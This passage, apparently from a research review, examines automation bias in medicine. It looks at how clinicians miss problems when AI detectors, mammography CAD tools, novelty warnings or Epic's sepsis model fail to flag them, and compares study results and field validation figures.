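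The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that resembled their work. Five of the nine that did used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that found the bias in experts doing realistic tasks reported much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to check the advice.

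Rates of commission errors also vary widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong instructions, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to show that people have become more careful.

The West Point experiment could not measure omission errors, because it gave participants no chance to act without advice. Many recent experiments also reveal little about what people do when a detector gives no warning. In the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, the most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with an incorrect recommendation. One study in the review found that people had more trouble spotting targets that the AI had missed than spotting its false alarms.

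Researchers have also recently tested whether people notice when an aid gets better or worse. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants used an aid whose reliability changed during the experiment and got immediate feedback on their performance. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust in it did not. If that also happens outside the laboratory, asking staff how much they trust a detector will not reveal that its sensitivity has fallen.

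### Students, failure rates and short sessions

Skitka's comparison is good evidence that an aid can cause omission errors, because both groups faced the same six events and the instruments showed everything they needed. It is much weaker evidence of how often such errors happen at work. Pilots and doctors have much stronger reasons to check their instruments than students taking part for course credit, who lose nothing by missing a gauge. Professionals also know their instruments and may notice that something looks wrong without a warning. The survey's null results suggest that these differences matter.

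The high failure rates in experiments, however, could lead researchers to underestimate omission errors at work. Researchers need enough failures to count, so Skitka's monitor failed 12 times in little more than an hour. A detector at work may go months without a noticeable miss, and people who have never seen an aid fail seem to check it less, as the life-support experiments found.

Longer experiments can test this to some extent. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people drove a partly automated car several times before the system failed at the end of the final drive. Their trust rose slightly over the early drives and then levelled off. When the system failed, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, and two hit an obstacle. But a few drives give people far less experience than most have with the automation they use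 at work.

Simulated tools can also affect what an experiment measures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment in which radiologists believed they were using a new AI product. The researchers made its first 10 suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The review points out that the experiment measures how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice, not how they would work with a real tool.

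Most of these laboratory tasks also differ from novelty detection in that people could easily check the aid. Skitka's unaided students missed only 3% of the silent events, so almost anyone who looked at the instruments could see what the monitor had missed. A doctor looking at an unfamiliar X-ray may have no instrument that shows whether the model can read it, and could then check every image carefully and still not know that the model's answer was wrong.

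## Expert readers when a detection tool misses

Specialists reading the kind of image they see every day can also miss more when an aid gives no warning. An early test of this followed up on the British mammography trial described above, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases twice, once with the detection tool's marks and once without. The marks did not significantly change how many cancers the readers caught. But the tool had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how its misses affected the readers.

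In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore gave 20 of those readers a new set of 60 cases with the tool's marks. Thirty were cancers, chosen so that the tool had missed 20 of them, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine. The readers caught 52% of the cancers, against 76% with the tool in the trial. Because the new cancers might have been harder to detect, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the tool.

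| Cancers | Number | Caught with the tool | Caught without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers later re-read the films, knowing where each cancer was, and their answers suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Leaving those out narrows the overall gap to 61% against 73%. For unmarked cancers, the gap becomes the 33% against 54% quoted earlier, which is based on only five cancers.

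A stricter threshold for recall may explain more of the missed cancers than overlooking does. Readers with the tool also wrongly recalled fewer healthy patients whose films had no marks, 6% compared with 12% for readers without it. Under the usual model in signal detection theory, if readers without the tool had been strict enough to recall only 6% of those patients, they would have caught about 39% of the unmarked cancers. A stricter threshold would then account for 15 points of the 21-point drop in detection from 54% to 33%. This estimate is rough because there were so few cancers, but it fits the raised threshold described earlier.

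The researchers planned the comparison only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed in skill. Readers with the tool did worse even on cancers it marked correctly, where it should have helped them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the tool's misses don't explain the whole gap. But 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, which should have favoured the group with the tool.

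The researchers also raised the tool's failure rate on purpose, so the results can't show how often readers make such errors in a clinic. The results are more informative about a detector whose sensitivity has fallen without anyone noticing, because the readers knew the tool as a sensitive one and nobody told them it would now miss two-thirds of the cancers. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

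### Help and harm behind an average near zero

The tool's misses had a much smaller effect in the original trial. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, compared each reader's verdicts on the same case with and without the tool. Readers using the tool failed to recall 59.4% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 57.1% without it, and the difference was not significant. The absence of marks did help readers with healthy patients, reducing false recalls from 15.5% to 9.7%.

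The researchers also watched readers at work and saw some treat a missing mark as evidence against a recall. They found no evidence in the trial or the later experiment that readers searched unmarked films less carefully, but they could not rule it out.

The trial's readers missed 24.7% of all cancers without the tool. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that the readers would have missed only 14.3% with it if they had acted on every correct mark and still caught everything they caught unaided. They actually missed 24.2%. Either they had mostly ignored the tool, or it had helped them find some cancers and made them more likely to miss others.

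Povyakalo and colleagues devised a way to tell these apart. They gave each cancer a difficulty, *d*, which is the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They gave each reader an ability score, *a*, also from the readings without the tool:

a = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls patients at random scores 0, and one who never errs scores 1. The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to estimate how likely a reader of ability *a* was to recall a cancer of difficulty *d*. They did this once for the readings with the tool and once for those without, and subtracted:

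impact(d, a) = p_with(d, a) − p_without(d, a)

The tool raised the estimated chance of a recall from 66% to 75% for a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer that 28% of readers missed. It lowered the estimated chance from 74% to 51% for a reader with an ability of 0.76 and a cancer that half of readers missed. An average over all readers and cancers would blend these two effects.

The researchers used a plot of the estimates to divide the readers and the cancers into groups, then checked the groups against the actual verdicts. With the tool, the 44 less able readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most able caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). That is roughly 32 more correct recalls in the large group and 13 fewer in the small one.

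The harm to the best readers is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. Luck may also explain part of the apparent harm, since some of the six probably did unusually well without the tool and would have done worse on another reading with or without it. The researchers reply that ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so this is only weak reassurance.

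The evidence linking the effect to missing marks is also indirect. The tool's misses are an obvious possible cause, since it had missed most of the difficult cancers. But when the researchers divided the cancers by whether the tool had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group.

### Newer studies of missing marks

Few recent experiments test how clinicians respond when a warning is missing. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert as positive evidence of safety, and describes the problem as almost entirely overlooked.

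*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern equivalent of the 2004 experiment. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

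The running example assumed that people miss 60% of the problems that a detector doesn't flag. These readers missed 61%, and the readers with the tool in the 2004 experiment also missed about 61% of the 20 cancers it had failed to mark. Readers without a tool also missed many of the same cancers, 29% in the new study and about 43% in the old one. The tool may therefore have added 32 percentage points to the miss rate in the new study and about 18 in the old one.

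Taib and colleagues tested the same people twice, so differences between groups of readers can't explain their result. But the round with the AI always came second, so anything else that changed between the rounds could have contributed. The readers also recalled fewer healthy patients whose films the AI had wrongly marked, and their median specificity on those films rose from 21% to 39%. A general reluctance to recall patients in the second round would produce both changes.

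The eye tracking partly supports the idea that people search less when a tool has marked nothing. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less and so left lesions undetected. However, a 6% drop in the fixation rate is small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers that the readers had caught. Some readers may have looked in the right place and decided against a recall.

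Lowering the AI's threshold would reduce its misses but slow readers down. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time in the study was 25 seconds for films with no marks and 34 seconds for films with four or more. The researchers advise AI companies to reduce misses without adding marks.

An AI can change how people search without reducing their average performance. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tested 12 screening radiologists on 150 mammograms. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), their sensitivity was 81.7% without the AI and 87.2% with it, and their specificity was also slightly higher with the AI. With it, they spent an average of 5.4 seconds on the lesions, up from 4.4, and less time on the rest of the breast. This helps when the AI has marked the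 right place, but a cancer it has missed is in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice can strongly influence readers even when they can check it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating suggested by a simulated AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

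A randomised trial has since found a smaller loss with a language model. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

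That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It may have been larger for doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it. But every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT and had taken the course, so the results can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice or whether the course helped.

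In most of these experiments, the researchers invented the AI's errors. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, used a working AI and its real mistakes. The researchers trained the AI on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from three collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which the researchers attribute to covariate shift.

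Twenty-eight participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimates in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cutoff that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, a participant who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, in agreement with it. In another 29, correct advice from the AI led a participant to correct a wrong estimate. On average, estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it, even though more of them switched to the wrong side of the cutoff than to the right side.

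The 7% figure understates how persuasive the AI's errors were, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. The figure may also include some changes that the AI didn't cause, because people often give a different estimate the second time and no group repeated the task without the AI. Limiting participants to ten seconds per image did not make switches from a right estimate to a wrong one more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

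Experts sometimes correct a machine's mistakes more often than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied screening in which a second reader sees the first reader's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high with an AI first reader as with a human one. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

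### Novices and experts

Experience usually protects somewhat against wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false marks. The share of falsely marked scans that readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without the AI to 23% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. In the pathology experiment, participants with more years of practice also moved less towards the AI's estimates, although only two of the 28 had under five years' experience.

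Similar differences appear during training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that wrong estimates of cancer risk made early-stage residents in breast imaging less accurate, while advanced residents' performance stayed stable. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study in which even senior radiologists who were given explanations of the AI's output made biased decisions in about one in six cases with manipulated advice. Among junior readers, the explanations cut the rate from 41.7% to 20.0%.

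Less experienced people can also gain much from an AI that is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), students' accuracy in reading X-rays rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. Across all participants, including the students, accuracy rose by 13.4 points and fell by 4.8, so the qualified participants gained at least as much from good advice and lost much less from bad advice. Hall's *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (2026) reports that, in a larger study, an AI helped general radiologists detect cancer about as well as breast specialists.

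Researchers have not found that experience gives the same protection when a tool fails to mark a cancer. The readers whose sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% had years of practice, and Povyakalo and colleagues found the clearest harm among the most able readers in the trial. Hall describes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser says that experienced readers judged the AI's false marks well but tended to miss the cancers it had left unmarked.

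One reason may be that a missing mark gives an expert nothing in particular to judge. Another may be that the best readers catch more cancers to begin with. Without the tool, the six most able readers in the trial caught 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 caught 29%, so a tool that discouraged recalls could reduce the first group's detection rate more. But all of these readers were screening professionals, and nobody has run the same tests on beginners, whose detection rate might fall even further when a mark is missing.

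## Experiments that tell people an input is unfamiliar

Most of the aids in the experiments so far looked for the problem itself, such as a cancer or a failing gauge. A novelty warning gives people a reason to doubt the model's answer, but they still have to work out the right one. Few experiments have tested such warnings directly. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reports the most favourable results.

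Participants in these experiments received an AI's predictions and could adjust them. An AI may be further off on inputs unlike its training data, so people should ideally adjust those predictions more. Suppose, for example, that an AI trained on small houses prices them €10,000 too low on average and large houses €50,000 too low. Someone who knew this would add €10,000 to the estimates for small houses and €50,000 to those for large ones. Adding €30,000 to every estimate would leave each one €20,000 away from the best prediction.

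The participants made their adjustments too similar. Those who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs were 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than those who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on inputs with unusual feature values cut this distance by an average of 35%. An endorsement, which told people that the values were normal, cut it by 28%, and the two messages together cut it by 49%. If people who saw no messages did as badly as those who saw a mixture in the first experiment, people who saw both messages were still 24% to 41% further off than those who saw only one kind of input.

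The messages still helped in a third experiment, which added "fringeliers", inputs with values just outside the range of the training data. Warnings could backfire on such inputs, because the AI may be nearly as good on them as on familiar ones, and a person who makes a large correction would overshoot.

The warnings depended on the feature values, and the researchers' summary of the three experiments mentions no condition in which a warning was missing or wrong, so *Warnings and Endorsements* can't show the effect of a missed warning. Some of the 35% improvement may have come from people making smaller adjustments when no warning appeared, which is a mistake if the detector has missed something. A real detector is also most likely to miss borderline inputs, like the child's X-ray that scored just below the threshold.

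Endorsements would turn every miss into a false assurance. In the running example, wrong endorsements would rise from 10 to 70 when the detector's sensitivity fell, but more than 99% of all endorsements would still be right, so staff who checked a few would probably not notice the increase. One advantage of endorsements over silence is that they stop if the detector stops altogether, which people may notice.

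### Doctors' reactions to alerts

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022), Radensky, Burson and colleagues interviewed eight physicians, four of them radiologists, as they judged 26 chest X-rays with a mock-up of a pneumonia-detection AI. Some of the X-rays looked like children's, and some of those carried an alert that the image differed from the training data. Other alerts flagged very high or very low confidence, or a heat map showing that the AI had relied on an area outside the lungs.

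Of the eight physicians, all four non-radiologists wanted the unfamiliar-input alert, but only one radiologist did. Four physicians said they had disregarded the AI's suggestion because of the alert. One found it a nuisance for an AI to be "making an excuse for itself". Another thought the AI's confidence figure was enough, although a network can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data.

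After an alert about a misplaced heat map, not an unfamiliar input, one physician said, "It improved my confidence in the AI's abilities". Trusting a system more because it detects its own mistakes is reasonable, but if many doctors react this way, each correct alert will make the absence of an alert more reassuring, even when the system has missed something.

Each physician also judged unfamiliar X-rays without an alert, which comes close to testing a missed warning. The researchers analysed the physicians' comments and ratings but did not compare their accuracy with and without the alert, and eight people would have been too few for a useful comparison.

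In a second study, 33 radiologists judged two sets of nine X-rays, one with alerts for high and low confidence and one without. The alerts did not significantly improve accuracy. The study left out the unfamiliar-input alert, so it provides little evidence about novelty warnings. It is also weak evidence against confidence alerts, because the radiologists had already answered seven of the eight relevant cases correctly, on average, before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the display showed the AI's confidence as a percentage with or without an alert.

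An earlier experiment, reported in *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), gave people information about the model's training data instead of an alert. According to a summary by Radensky and colleagues, people who could see this information were less likely to follow wrong recommendations on abnormal images. Their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they also rejected some correct recommendations.

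### When the system withholds its answer

A system that detects a doubtful input can also hide the model's answer and leave the decision to a person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians treating simulated patients who had acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition needed its own treatment. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions.

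| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood that a withheld prediction did not mean the AI thought the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way, or that the predictions left on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions. If the first explanation is right, people can take even an explicit instruction to decide for themselves as reassurance.

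Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had never used one in their practice, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the two groups also differed in age and profession. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison.

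Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every wrong one. A real detector would let some wrong predictions through, and people might trust those more because they know the system withholds doubtful answers.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found some evidence of such an effect. They gave 455 people eight financial decisions. One group always received AI advice. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available". Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% of the first group and 53.3% of the second switched to the recommended option. Among everyone else, the shares were 73.4% and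 68.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, so what was missing had no bearing on the quality of the remaining advice. The confident participants still accepted more of it. This did no harm because all of the advice was sound, but the same tendency could lead people to accept a wrong answer that a detector had failed to withhold.

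Greater trust may not explain the effect, however. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to reduced mental effort, since people who receive fewer recommendations have fewer to weigh against their own judgement. The comparison group was also twice advised to switch to an option that was no better than the best alternative. This may have made confident people in that group less willing to follow the AI's advice, which would account for part of the gap between the groups.

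### Noticing unfamiliar inputs without a warning

A missed warning matters less if people can recognise an unfamiliar input themselves. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on models under covariate shift. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compares familiar and unfamiliar inputs on three datasets. Two involve predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. For example, a young defendant would be unfamiliar to an AI that had learned only from older ones. The third involves guessing people's professions from short biographies.

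In the two reoffending tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases, including when the AI was wrong. People working with the AI occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases, which did not happen on familiar ones. But in the biography task, participants agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases. People therefore don't reliably become more cautious on their own, even when they have some relevant knowledge.

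Liu and colleagues also let some participants change details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. These participants found the AI more useful in some tasks, but their decisions did not improve. In the reoffending tasks, they were more likely to fixate on age and race.

Another approach builds the uncertainty into the answer. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people labeled photographs, some of them heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. Some participants saw a list of possible labels, built to include the right one about 95% of the time on familiar images. The list was longer when the image was hard for the model, so its length acted as a kind of warning. People were more accurate on the corrupted images with this list than with the model's top guess or its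 top ten, but less accurate on ordinary images.

The mathematical guarantee behind such lists does not cover corrupted images, but the lists in this experiment still usually contained the right label. The experiment therefore tested a signal that kept working on unfamiliar inputs. A short list without the right label would be like a missed warning, and could mislead people badly.

### The effect of a stated accuracy figure

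When no warning appears, people may fall back on what they have heard about the system's overall accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. All saw the same model predictions, but some were told the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others were given no figure.

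The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its prediction and how much they said they trusted it. This effect shrank after participants learned, halfway through, that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases. In two further versions of the experiment, stated accuracy still influenced people who had seen the model score 100%, but had at most a very small effect on those who had seen it score 55%. Offering a small bonus for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

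People can therefore correct a misleading accuracy figure once they see how the model performs. But Yin and colleagues gave them the model's score, which hospital staff often lack for a new environment. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, points out that accuracy measured on one dataset becomes unreliable when the inputs change. A hospital might likewise keep quoting a detector's original sensitivity of 90% after the true figure fell to 30%.

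Telling people how good an AI is can protect them from a poor one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies with an AI's advice. When the AI was poor and they didn't know it, they did worse than they could on their own. Once the researchers revealed how good the AI was, the participants' performance recovered. A good AI improved their judgements whether or not they knew how good it was.

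*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites a finding that stating any accuracy for an AI increases people's reliance on it, even 50% in a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. In the paper's own experiment, members of the public judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. Correcting the AI's confidence figures to match its real success rate did not significantly improve how people relied on it, but expressing the corrected figures as frequencies, such as nine out of ten similar cases, seemed to help. A novelty warning might also work better as a frequency, but the experiment did not test one.

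Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had no performance figures for a model, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. Those are probably the easier cases, so people could come to trust a model that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

### Learning to correct a misleading signal

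With enough practice, people can adjust to some faulty signals. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to predict whether an AI was right based on its stated confidence. Over 50 trials, they learned to correct for consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. When the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence went with wrong answers, many participants struggled to adapt. Some detectors produced a comparable reversal on the bowel tissue images described earlier.

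General advice to be careful seems less useful than experience with the signal. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two image classification tasks in which the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau deliberately lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through. Asking participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. The experiment resembles a system that deteriorates in use, but the advice itself got worse, not a detector meant to warn people about it.

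### An experiment still to be done

These experiments show that accurate warnings can help people treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently, at least in simple prediction tasks. None tested what happens when people learn to depend on accurate novelty warnings and the detector then starts to miss unfamiliar inputs. The 2004 mammography experiment came close to testing this, but its tool was designed to detect cancers rather than images that a model might misread.

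An experiment could start with radiologists using a diagnostic model and a novelty detector that flags nearly all unfamiliar images. They would find out afterwards which answers had been wrong, so they could learn that the warnings were reliable. Without telling them, the researchers would then switch to images from a new hospital, where the detector flags only 30% of the unfamiliar ones. A second group would judge the same images with the model but no detector. Comparing the two groups' errors on unflagged images would show how many the missing warnings had caused. A third group could see an explicit "no problem" message on unflagged images, to test whether it does more harm than silence.

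The main obstacle is that unflagged problems are rare. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in people's miss rate from 20% to 30%, each group would need to make about 290 judgements of such problems, and more if each person made several. If 1% of images were novel and each of those was a problem, each group would have to judge about 290,000 images with a detector whose sensitivity was 90%, or about 41,000 with one whose sensitivity was 30%. Researchers would therefore have to include a far higher proportion of unfamiliar images than is normal in a hospital, and the experiment could then underestimate the harm, as other experiments with high failure rates may have done.

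## Detection tools in routine use

An experiment on missed novelty warnings would need very many images to collect enough misses. Hospitals already treat that many patients and record what happens to each one, so researchers can count the cases a tool failed to flag. They have done this most thoroughly for sepsis alerts and mammography, and much less for bedside monitors that compute a novelty score.

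### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

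In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults there between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

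A tool can miss two-thirds of cases and still produce many alerts because patients without the condition far outnumber those with it. At Michigan, the model flagged 17% of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, producing 6,128 false alarms. If it had missed every case of sepsis, it would still have produced 88% as many alerts. The absence of an alert was weak evidence against sepsis, lowering its probability only from 6.6% to 5.4%.

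A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the model's accuracy fell when the researchers used only earlier scores. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' suspicions, since doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already think a patient may have sepsis.

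That would make a missing alert especially misleading. If a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and so orders no tests, the score stays low partly because there are no test results. The doctor may then take the low score as independent confirmation that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but argues that its definition of sepsis was imprecise because it relied on billing codes alone. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other models also had lower AUROCs in hospitals' validation studies than in the company's own tests, and that the hospitals' results varied widely.

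Staff would probably have struggled to notice the misses. Michigan had more than five a day, each a patient who developed sepsis without an earlier alert. But one doctor sees only a few such patients, and many of them will have received treatment in time anyway. Calculating a miss rate means deciding what counts as sepsis and then searching the records of every patient, including the large majority who never had an alert.

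### Alarm load

Staff noticed false alarms much sooner. In April 2020, within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model was catching a larger or smaller share of sepsis cases.

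Staff may also leave alerts on but stop responding to them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this as much to workload and alert fatigue as to the model. The paper contrasts the Epic model with TREWS, a sepsis tool that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a prospective study at several hospitals, TREWS was associated with lower mortality and faster antibiotics. The two tools differ in so many ways that their different results can't be attributed to a single cause.

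### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied an unadjusted copy at three Boston-area hospitals in the most recent validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Staff did not see the model's scores, and the researchers applied the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

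| | First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | Second version, Boston area, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 38,455 | 31,951 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 (6.6%) | 1,049 (3.3%) |
| Cases flagged | 843 (33%) | 650 (62%) |
| Cases missed | 1,709 | 399 |
| False alarms | 6,128 | about 3,830 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| Chance of sepsis without an alert | 5.4% | 1.5% |

The second version caught nearly twice the share of sepsis cases, but the share of its alerts that were correct was almost the same, partly because sepsis was half as common in the Boston hospitals. Staff who judged the versions by how often an alert was right would have thought them about equally good.

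The columns can't be compared fairly because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the Boston figures include emergency visits. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using both versions to score the same 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Across the health systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

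Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%. This required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each site had adjusted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of cases without any fault in the software.

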